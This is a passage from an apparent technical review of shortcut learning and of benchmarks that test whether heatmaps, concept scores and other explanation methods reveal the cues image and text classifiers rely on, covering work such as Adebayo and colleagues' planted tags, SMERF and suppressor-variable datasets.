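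Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns, and found the combinations that best separated the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. For any set of images, $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

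$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues blurred images with a Gaussian filter to suppress texture and bent them along a grid to suppress shape, varying the strength of each alteration. They measured the damage on a scale where 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. When the two alterations did equal damage on this scale, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under the blur. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

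Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations, so the matching may not be what reversed the result. Before any matching, four of their five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion at one representative setting. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64.1% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. They also fitted the scale to the same 800 images they used as the undamaged baseline, with up to 512 components per image, so the scale may partly reflect peculiarities of those images.

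Gaussian blur is a questionable test of texture reliance because it also weakens edges. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. If blur mainly removed texture, the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet should have handled it well, because it had learned not to depend on texture. But of the types of distortion Geirhos and colleagues tested, only blur harmed this network more than the ordinary one. They suggest that the network depended on sharp edges, or that the paintings had given its training images too much fine detail.

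### Which of two useful features does a network learn?

In photographs, nobody controls how well shape or texture predicts the class. Hermann and Lampinen controlled this with Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every way. They selected training images in which two of the features always went together, so that both predicted the label perfectly, and trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 on them. They then trained a probe for each feature on images in which the features were uncorrelated, so a probe for shape could not succeed by using colour.

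When shape and colour both predicted the label, the probes decoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, the probes decoded shape better than texture. The order was the same in both networks, and it matched how easily probes could decode the features before training. Whether a network's design favours texture over shape therefore depends on the textures and shapes in the data, although the ImageNet results might suggest that it always favours texture.

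Training removed some information about the weaker feature. In two layers of AlexNet, probes recovered shape less accurately after training with matched colours than before training, although shape predicted every label. Features unrelated to the label also became harder to recover, but probes still did better than chance. The test by Scimeca and colleagues, in which networks followed colour when all cues matched, gives more direct evidence of which features networks use than these probe results do.

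Hermann and Lampinen also measured reliance in an experiment without images. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros, in which half of the digits carried an easy feature and the other half a difficult one. A single layer can compute the easy feature, but the difficult one takes more than one layer because it depends on whether exactly one of two particular digits is a 1. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They measured reliance on each feature by testing the network on inputs in which the other feature did not help predict the label.

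The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the correct label only 80% of the time. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the difficult feature only when the network relied on it. More powerful probes did little better. Whether an unused feature remains decodable therefore depends partly on how hard it is to compute.

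### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data in which they could set both. Each example has a core feature $z_c$ and a less predictive shortcut feature $z_s$, both numbers whose sign tends to match the label. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

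$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. A larger $\alpha$ amplifies a feature and so makes it more available without making it more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues defined a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on a shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier, which would also make some use of the shortcut. When the researchers amplified the shortcut enough, for instance 64-fold, networks preferred a shortcut that was right 85% of the time over a core feature that was right 90% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers, and networks whose units only add and scale their inputs showed little of it.

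Their theoretical analysis covers very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

where $\mu$ is the average size of the feature in the direction of the correct label, and increases with predictivity. For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.04 and 1.28, so an amplification of about 1.24 should be enough to tip the balance. The calculation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative. It therefore predicts the direction of the bias but says little about its size.

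In images, increasing the area that a feature covers can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. With photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background. Texture that fills a whole cue-conflict image has a similar advantage, although the larger area appears only at test time, after the network has learned its preferences.

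Predictivity and availability may be harder to separate in a trained network than in the formula. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the more a shortcut correlated with the label, the more available it was in trained models.

### From preference to reliance

A network can prefer texture when it conflicts with shape, but depend on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose, for example, that a network adds up evidence for each class, with 3 points for a clear texture and 2 for a clear shape, and picks the class with the most points. Suppose also that shape is clear in every photograph, but texture is clear in only 30% because many objects are smooth, small or out of focus.

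| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images with clear texture and shape | 100% texture decisions |
| Ordinary photographs without texture | 100% correct |
| Ordinary photographs without shape | 30% correct, plus lucky guesses |

If texture were clear in every photograph, removing either cue alone would not reduce accuracy. The suppression test would then show no reliance on texture or shape, even though the network would fail if both were removed. Replacing the texture with that of another class would still change every answer, because replacement adds evidence for a wrong class, whereas suppression only removes evidence. Reversed and random colours differ in the same way in Colored MNIST.

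Training can also make a network prefer shape to texture without making it rely more on shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet by shuffling and rotating patches of photographs. The network's accuracy fell about as much as an ordinary network's, but it should have fallen more if the network had come to depend on the overall shape of objects.

A texture preference on cue-conflict images is therefore good evidence that a network has learned texture and that a strong texture can override shape. The preference also helps predict mistakes on unusual photographs in which the cues disagree, such as one of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks like an elephant's. To estimate how often the network needs texture to recognise an ordinary cat, researchers have to alter photographs of ordinary cats, and the estimate will depend on how they alter them.

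## Tags, stripes and blur added to X-rays and dog photographs

Someone checking a finished network often doesn't know which cues to test, unlike the researchers who varied colour, shape and texture. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They planted cues in X-rays and photographs to test whether explanations would reveal such a problem. They concluded in 2022 that explanations can help confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects, but not discover an unknown one. Later studies support much of this, although some of the paper's evidence is weak.

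### Planting a cue and checking that it worked

The networks had three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The cues were a text tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues added one cue to every training image of a single class, such as the children who had not reached puberty, and trained the networks in the ordinary way. They then measured each network's reliance on the cue with a spurious score:

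$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network gives to an image without the cue, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If a network puts 100 untagged X-rays into age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 90 of them into the pre-puberty group, its score is 0.9. The cut-offs were 0.85 for a network that relies on the cue and 0.1 for a normal one.

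*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) shows why this check matters. Its networks were trained on five pairs of a target sound and an added background sound. They depended on the background in four pairs, such as birds with wind, but showed no sign of it for the pair of a dog and a clock.

The two thresholds leave out every network with moderate reliance. *Hide and Seek* (2026) includes them by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and training a separate network at each rate. It then tests whether an explanation's scores for the real content of the images track the networks' increasing reliance on the block.

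A high spurious score shows that the tag is enough to change the network's answer, but the network may still use the bones, which it needs to tell the four untagged age groups apart. The correct heatmap may therefore include some of the bones, although Adebayo and colleagues assume that it shows only the tag.

### Three measures for heatmaps

The four heatmap methods tested all date from 2017 or earlier. Gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network and discards negative signals.

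Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, $S$, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows results for the tag in the bone-age task. $E_r$ is a heatmap from a reliant network, $E_n$ is one from a normal network, and $g$ is the tag-only heatmap they considered correct.

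| Measure | Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | $S(E_r(x^{+}), g)$ | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_r(x), E_n(x))$ | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | $S(E_n(x^{+}), E_r(x^{+}))$ | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the correct heatmap | $S(E_n(x^{+}), g)$ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

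A high value is good on the known-cue measure and bad on all the others. Heatmaps highlighted the tag for reliant networks, but also for normal networks, whose answers the tag hardly affected. A large gap between the top and bottom rows would help a user, but the gap is only 0.09 for Gradient and at most 0.21. On the dog photographs, Gradient matched the correct heatmap slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71), so a user who saw a highlighted tag could not have told which kind of network had produced the heatmap.

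Background blur was harder to detect, with known-cue scores from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. But another table in the paper gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the bone-age images, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

### Do the heatmaps give no warning?

The cause-for-concern measure represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. If the reliant network's heatmaps look like a normal network's, she cannot detect the problem from them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this is the case for the tag and the stripes. But with the tag, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored only 0.32 to 0.42 over the three tasks, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. Read literally, these scores mean that the two kinds of network produced quite different heatmaps, so they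 do not support the conclusion.

They also do not show that the heatmaps give a warning. Two normal networks that start from different random settings may also produce different heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but do not report comparing normal networks with one another. If such pairs also scored about 0.37, the tag would have made no visible difference, whereas a score of 0.8 would mean that the heatmaps contained a clear trace of it. Even then, the engineer would have to notice something wrong without a normal network for comparison.

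Guided Backprop scored 0.64 to 0.75, which fits the conclusion better. But earlier research had found that methods of this type produce much the same heatmap whatever the network's upper layers contain. Its heatmaps may therefore have looked alike because the method is insensitive to what a network has learned, which would also help explain its high false-alarm scores.

Adebayo and colleagues also note that false-alarm scores are typically higher than cause-for-concern scores, and infer that heatmaps are more likely to cause a false alarm than to reveal an unknown cue. But the two measures use different images, and any two heatmaps of a tagged X-ray may look alike partly because both trace the tag's sharp outline.

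### Concept scores and training examples

The researchers also tested concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept vector. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers compared the scores of networks that relied on the planted cue with those of normal networks, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. When the planted cue was included as a concept, the test detected a difference for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. It detected no difference for any cue when only the ordinary concepts were included.

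They interpret the second result as high similarity, but a test can also fail to reject equality because it is too weak. Suppose each network had six concept scores, and four of one network's scores were lower than all six of the other's while the remaining two were higher. The test would not reject equality at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.14), although the two sets look quite different. The paper's tables record only whether each test rejected equality. To show that the scores were similar, the researchers would have needed to report the size of the difference and how large it could plausibly be.

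A method that scores only the concepts a user supplies cannot, by design, identify one that the user left out. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and did not work for stripes or blur.

Their last type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a given test image. Its quality is often measured by the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. Reliance on a planted cue raised this share, so the faulty network looked better than the normal one. This is probably because the top-ranked images for a tagged test image are also tagged, and all tagged training images belong to one class. A user who knows about tags could notice that the top-ranked images all have one. When the test images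 had no cue, the statistical test again found no difference, but it may again have been too weak to detect one.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

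| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who knew about possible cues and saw concept scores rejected the network that relied on the planted cue, with a median of 2. This agrees with the test results, because the concept scores included that cue by name.

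Among people who had not been told about possible cues, the results are less negative than the paper's summary suggests. All three kinds of explanation lowered their median rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3, and each difference from the predictions-only group was statistically significant. With heatmaps and concept scores, the median for the normal network stayed at 4, so these explanations made people warier of the reliant network in particular. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to deploy a network, but the explanations may still have contained information about the unknown cue. A one-point difference also needs caution, because people who knew about possible cues and saw only predictions gave the reliant network a higher median than the normal one.

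### Changing the labels to force reliance

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, instead established reliance on a cue by first making the original content a poor predictor of the label. They did this because they had found that a network trained on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds could do well from either the animal or the background alone. The dataset's makers had assumed that a network would use only the background because it matched the animal perfectly.

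Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays, half of them showing cancer. A program keeps each label with probability *r* = 0.7 and flips it otherwise. If a network uses only the anatomy, and its answers agree with the original labels on a share *q* of the images, it matches the new label 70% of the time on those images and 30% of the time on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

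which cannot exceed 0.7, even if the network reads every X-ray perfectly. In general the bound is the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. The program then adds a watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer", so a rule that uses the watermark scores 100%. A network with an expected accuracy above 70% must be using it. The 25% of flipped labels in Colored MNIST limit the shape rule to 75% for the same reason.

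A network can exceed the bound by chance on a small test set. With 20 images, a network that used the anatomy perfectly and didn't use the watermark would have a 0.8% chance of getting at least 19 right, but this chance shrinks quickly as the set grows.

For their main heatmap test, Zhou and colleagues set *r* to 0.5, so that only the added feature carried information about the label. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with one of five alterations, including a watermark, a blurred border and a change of brightness. In the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the importance should have fallen in the altered area. The best of the five methods was SHAP, which divides credit among features by a rule from game theory. It put an average of 69% of the importance in the altered area. That area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would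 have put about 40% there. SHAP did best on watermarks, particularly conspicuous ones, although users most need help finding hidden cues.

A network can also treat the absence of a watermark as evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted the place where the watermark would have appeared as part of the correct area. They found that heatmaps often highlighted the watermark's location better when it was present than when it was missing. The engineer with the untagged X-rays faces the same problem. A correct heatmap might warn the engineer by highlighting the empty place where the tag usually is, but these methods were poor at highlighting such places.

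For text, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the networks could have reached their accuracy of over 97% only by using these words. The networks used attention, a set of weights for combining the words of a text that many people read as importance scores. In the first network, the changed words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The changed words may receive so little attention because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies the weights.

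Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. All but one selected the changed words almost perfectly, and the other mostly selected the first few words of each review. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, and those in the other half were uninformative. The models still selected almost only articles, but some chose uninformative ones instead of useful ones.

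With *r* at 0.5, Zhou and colleagues were more certain of the correct explanation than Adebayo and colleagues were. But at that setting the network has no real task left to learn, whereas a bone-age network has to combine a planted cue with anatomy. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on such datasets before applying it to a real network.

### More evidence of false alarms

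Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Feature salience* that heatmaps can highlight a feature whether or not it helps the network predict the label. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions: with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no images. They then ran five heatmap methods on the same test images with and without the watermark.

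The watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, however the network was trained. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 to 3%, in a comparison of the first two conditions. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical scale for brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged, two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

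Some of this highlighting may be correct. Networks that had never seen a watermark became less accurate on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their output. Networks trained with watermarks on half of each class may have used the watermark to infer what it covered. But a user looking for a spurious cue needs to know whether the network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", and the heatmaps barely showed that.

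Concept methods can also raise false alarms, although Adebayo and colleagues had found them less prone to this than heatmaps. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) examined a skin-cancer network whose training images had never included a particular artificial mark, the outline of a microscope lens. They added the mark to the images used for the check and gradually increased its correlation with melanoma. A probe's score for the mark rose with the correlation, while the scores from two kinds of concept vector were high at every level of correlation. Janizek and colleagues had imagined the same error for a hospital marker on X-rays.

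Rane and colleagues' method divides the variation in a layer's activations jointly among all the listed concepts and the label. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to a mark the networks had not seen in training. In networks trained with the mark, its importance at the output rose to 43% as they relied on it more. When two concepts overlap, the method assigns the shared part to the stronger one, which limits false alarms but could hide a weaker cue that the network uses.

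The method also measures how much of the variation in a network's output the concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the list lacks an important concept, though it does not identify which one, or that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

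### Searching for cues that nobody has named

Some newer methods generate their own list of possible cues. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for unexpected associations in models that match images to text. A program captions every image in a collection and extracts the objects, settings and expressions in the captions. It then compares how often each one occurs in the images the model ranks highest for a query with how often it occurs in the whole collection. For the query "good" on photographs of faces, one model tended to rank smiling people higher. The method also detected associations that the researchers had planted, such as a link with greyscale images.

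The captions need not be accurate. If the program mentions a smile in 80% of the pictures that contain one and 10% of those that don't, a true excess of 20 percentage points among the top-ranked images appears as an excess of 14. This holds only if the error rates are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. If the captions never mention a feature, such as background blur, they can't reveal a model's reliance on it.

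*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. It finds candidate cues, then runs the classifier on texts that contain a cue but don't have its usual label. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further with altered texts. The conflicting examples serve the same purpose as the blue squares and red circles in the opening example.

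Heatmaps can also help when a program summarises many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heatmaps with labelled image segments to measure how much importance each kind of segment receives. This revealed planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. The method needs a segment that matches the cue, which Adebayo and colleagues could not obtain for stripes or blur. Real shortcuts may also lack a clear outline. In chest X-rays, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found tentative signs of shortcuts spread over many regions.

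Even with a correct explanation, the user needs knowledge of the subject to decide whether a cue is spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays. The networks' heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung.

People may not apply that knowledge even when they have it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, told 59 participants that an AI might fail on new images if the examples in its explanation were too similar to the original. The participants then rated a simulated system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger and explained each decision with five similar images. The average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when all five had the same irrelevant background as the original,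 a sign that the system relied on it, and 53.6 when the backgrounds varied. The difference was not statistically significant. The ratings did vary with relevant features, such as the person's distance from the tracks, so the participants were not simply inattentive. Only five participants rated the system clearly higher when the background varied, while 14 preferred it to stay the same.

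## Letters and boxes: heatmaps checked against a known rule

Adebayo and colleagues added tags and stripes to X-rays, each of which gave a network a single cue. A network may instead combine several objects, so that the object the correct heatmap marks varies between images. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built a test for such cases called SMERF. They chose a rule, labeled simple pictures by it, and trained a network until it followed the rule on new pictures. Most heatmap methods did fairly well when the rule involved one object, but poorly when it involved several. Researchers still disagree about what the correct heatmap is, even when they know the rule.

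### Which objects a heatmap should mark

Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. The objects are the letter A or B, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. Any of them can be missing, which makes 12 combinations. Of the seven rules for labelling the pictures, one uses only the large box and another uses only the letter. A third gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. The other four are conditional rules, in which one object determines which of the others matters.

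Under one conditional rule, a picture with the large box is labeled 1 if it also contains the small box and 0 otherwise. A picture without the large box is labeled 0 if it shows the letter A and 1 if it shows the letter B.

| Contents | Label | Must mark | Must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or small box alone | undefined | – | – |
| A or B alone | 0 for A, 1 for B | letter | – |
| Small box with A or B | 0 for A, 1 for B | letter | small box |
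| Large box alone | 0 | large box | – |
| Large box with A or B | 0 | large box | letter |
| Both boxes | 1 | both boxes | – |
| Both boxes with A or B | 1 | both boxes | letter |

The rule gives no label to the two combinations in the first row, so the researchers left them out. When the large box is alone, the answer also depends on the small box being absent. A heatmap cannot mark that absence, because the small box could have been anywhere.

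To check that the network had learned the rule, Kim and colleagues tested it on 400 new pictures of each remaining combination. A network that ignored the small box would give the same answer for the large box alone as for both boxes, so it would get one of the two wrong. The trained network got at least 97.5% right in every combination except both boxes with a B, where it got 91%. For the two single-object rules, accuracy was 100% in every combination.

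One common way to score a heatmap is to keep only its most important pixels, as many as the correct region contains. The score is the area shared by the kept pixels and the correct region, divided by the total area they cover. If the correct region has 100 pixels and 80 of the top 100 fall inside it, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. But a heatmap can get a perfect score even if it also highlights a wrong object. If it gives every pixel of the correct object an importance of 1 and every pixel of a wrong object 0.8, the kept pixels all lie in the correct object.

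Kim and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the shares of the total importance in the right and wrong objects, which were 75% and 24% in an example with these values. They counted a heatmap as a success if more than half of its importance was in the right objects, and as a failure if the wrong objects received more than the right ones. The large box covers only 2.4% of the picture, so a heatmap with no information about the network would fall far short of the half needed for success.

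### One object, several objects and a stadium

The researchers tested ten heatmap methods, or 15 counting variants. Under the single-object rules, most methods put more than half of the importance in the right object on average. The exceptions were Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and DeConvNet, a similar method. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, succeeded in every combination under both rules.

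Even under these rules, the heatmaps got worse as the pictures became more crowded. When a picture also contained an irrelevant object, some of the importance moved from the relevant object to the irrelevant one, although all the network's answers were still correct.

Every method's average score fell under the five rules that involve several objects. Only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes importance back from the output one layer at a time, succeeded in every combination under any of these rules, and it did so only under the rule that requires both boxes. Under the conditional rule in the table, 13 of the 15 methods scored worst on pictures with the large box and a B, where most of them gave the letter more importance than the box.

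Integrated Gradients was among the better methods, but it marked essentially every object under every rule, so someone who did not already know which rule the network followed could learn little about it from the heatmaps. In two larger types of network, the methods again did worse on complex rules than on simple ones.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still classified 93 to 99% of the pictures correctly, but the heatmaps got worse. Every method fell far short of success in its worst combination, even under the single-object rules. However, some of the importance that the heatmaps assign to the background may be correct. A white box is easy to detect on black, but against a bright crowd the network may have to compare the box with its surroundings to find it, even though those surroundings have no connection with the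 label.

### A feature that cancels noise

A suppressor variable is a feature that has no association with the label but improves predictions when a model combines it with another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain the problem with a linear model that has two inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the example in its simplest form:

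$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s$$

Here $s$ is the signal the model should recover, and $d$ is unrelated noise. If $s$ is 3 and $d$ is 5, the model receives $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 5$. It can recover the signal exactly by computing $x_1 - x_2$, with weights of 1 and −1. But $x_2$ contains only noise, so nobody could predict $y$ from it alone. Its weight can even be much larger than $x_1$'s. If $x_2$ records the noise at a tenth of its size, the model has to multiply it by −10 to cancel the noise in $x_1$.

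Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who learns that sex was important to the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease or, knowing that it does not, that the model is faulty.

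They therefore propose that an explanation should mark a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. To test this, they generated 8-by-8-pixel images with a signal in the upper and lower left corners and a noise pattern in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner had no association with the label, but a linear classifier could use it to remove the noise from the upper left.

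Most of the methods, including SHAP, LRP and LIME, assigned considerable importance to the upper right corner. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input, stayed at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the classifier was almost always right. The best methods, which scored close to 1, measure how each pixel varies with the model's output or do something closely related. For an accurate model, this is nearly the same as the pixel's association with the label, which defined the correct answer, so their success was expected.

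### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. Their 64-by-64 images contain a T or L shape made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris. There are four tasks:

- in the linear task, the image has a T near one corner or an L near the opposite one;
- in the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead of being added to it;
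- in the third task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations;
- in the fourth task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match.

The background was random noise, smoothed random noise, or a greyscale photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape can act as a suppressor by helping a network estimate the background underneath the shape. The researchers tested 16 heatmap methods on three types of network, using only tasks and networks that reached about 80% accuracy or more.

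Smoothing the noise lowered the heatmaps' scores in most cases, as the suppressor account predicts. No method was best throughout, and networks with similar accuracy could produce heatmaps of very different quality. In the third and fourth tasks, a simple edge filter that does not use the network beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds. The result for the third task is weaker evidence, because the networks could learn that task only when the shapes were very conspicuous.

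Suppression does not explain every misplaced heatmap. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues described earlier, heatmaps assigned the watermark similar importance even for networks that were trained without watermarks and so could not have learned to subtract them.

The fourth task also reveals a problem with the proposed definition of importance. In each class, each shape is bright in half of the images and dark in the other half, so no single pixel of the T or the L is associated with the label. Only the two shapes together determine it. The researchers reasonably count both shapes as the correct region, but testing one pixel at a time would exclude every pixel in the shapes. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both a heatmap and a test of association select, but in this task that would remove the pixels that determine the label.

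### True to the model or true to the data

People often reply that a weight on a suppressor accurately describes what the model computes. In the two-input example, the model does use $x_2$. Changing only the recorded value of $x_2$ from 5 to 6, with $x_1$ still at 8, lowers the output from 3 to 2. But if the maker of the data changes the noise $d$ itself from 5 to 6, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays at 3. The output depends on the input $x_2$ but not on the factor $d$, so an explanation that correctly gives weight to $x_2$ can still mislead readers into thinking that $d$ affects the output.

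*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses this choice for SHAP, which estimates a model's output when only some of the features are known. The interventional version fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. It is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. The observational version is "true to the data" because it fills in values that tend to occur with the known ones. The paper argues that the right choice depends on the application.

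The observational version still gives a suppressor credit. Suppose $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The interventional version then gives $x_2$ a credit of $-d$, while the observational version gives it $(s-d)/4$, which is usually smaller in magnitude but rarely zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists both versions among the methods that credit suppressors.

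According to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), the researchers behind the two versions tested them on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. They compared how well each version helped applicants lower their predicted risk by changing a feature. The interventional version did better, and the researchers concluded that explanations should be true to the model for most uses. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* objects that this separates the model from the people it is applied to. Lowering the predicted risk is also different from lowering the real risk, since changing a suppressor may change a bank's estimate without making the borrower any more likely to repay.

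Haufe and colleagues argue that people need different explanations for different purposes. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses $x_2$, because deleting it would make the predictions worse. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex needs to know why. The model may treat sex as evidence of ability, or it may use it to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature. The weight alone does not distinguish these cases. The usual check of an explanation is to remove the features it marks as important and see whether accuracy falls. This check does not distinguish the cases either, because removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy.

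If a heatmap is meant to show which inputs a network uses, these benchmarks count some correct heatmaps as errors. But people often read a heatmap as showing the evidence for the label, and the benchmarks show that this reading is unsafe. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that the methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, such as a hospital tag, which unlike suppressors predict the label on their own in the training data.

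### Setting the network's weights by hand

Checking whether an explanation is true to a model requires knowing what the model does. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that designing the data is not enough to provide this knowledge, because networks can reach perfect accuracy by using different information. To recognise a square, for example, a network may use the whole shape, its straight sides or only its corners. In one experiment, the images contained relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The trained network scored 100% on the training data but used only the objects at the edge.

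This worry also applies to SMERF. Accuracy in all 12 combinations is good evidence that the network distinguishes pictures with a box from pictures without one, but the network may detect the box from a single corner. A heatmap that marked only this corner would be correct but could get a lower overlap score.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to design the network as well as the data and set its weights by hand. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. For each target colour (*R*, *G*, *B*), it checks every pixel (*r*, *g*, *b*) with the formula

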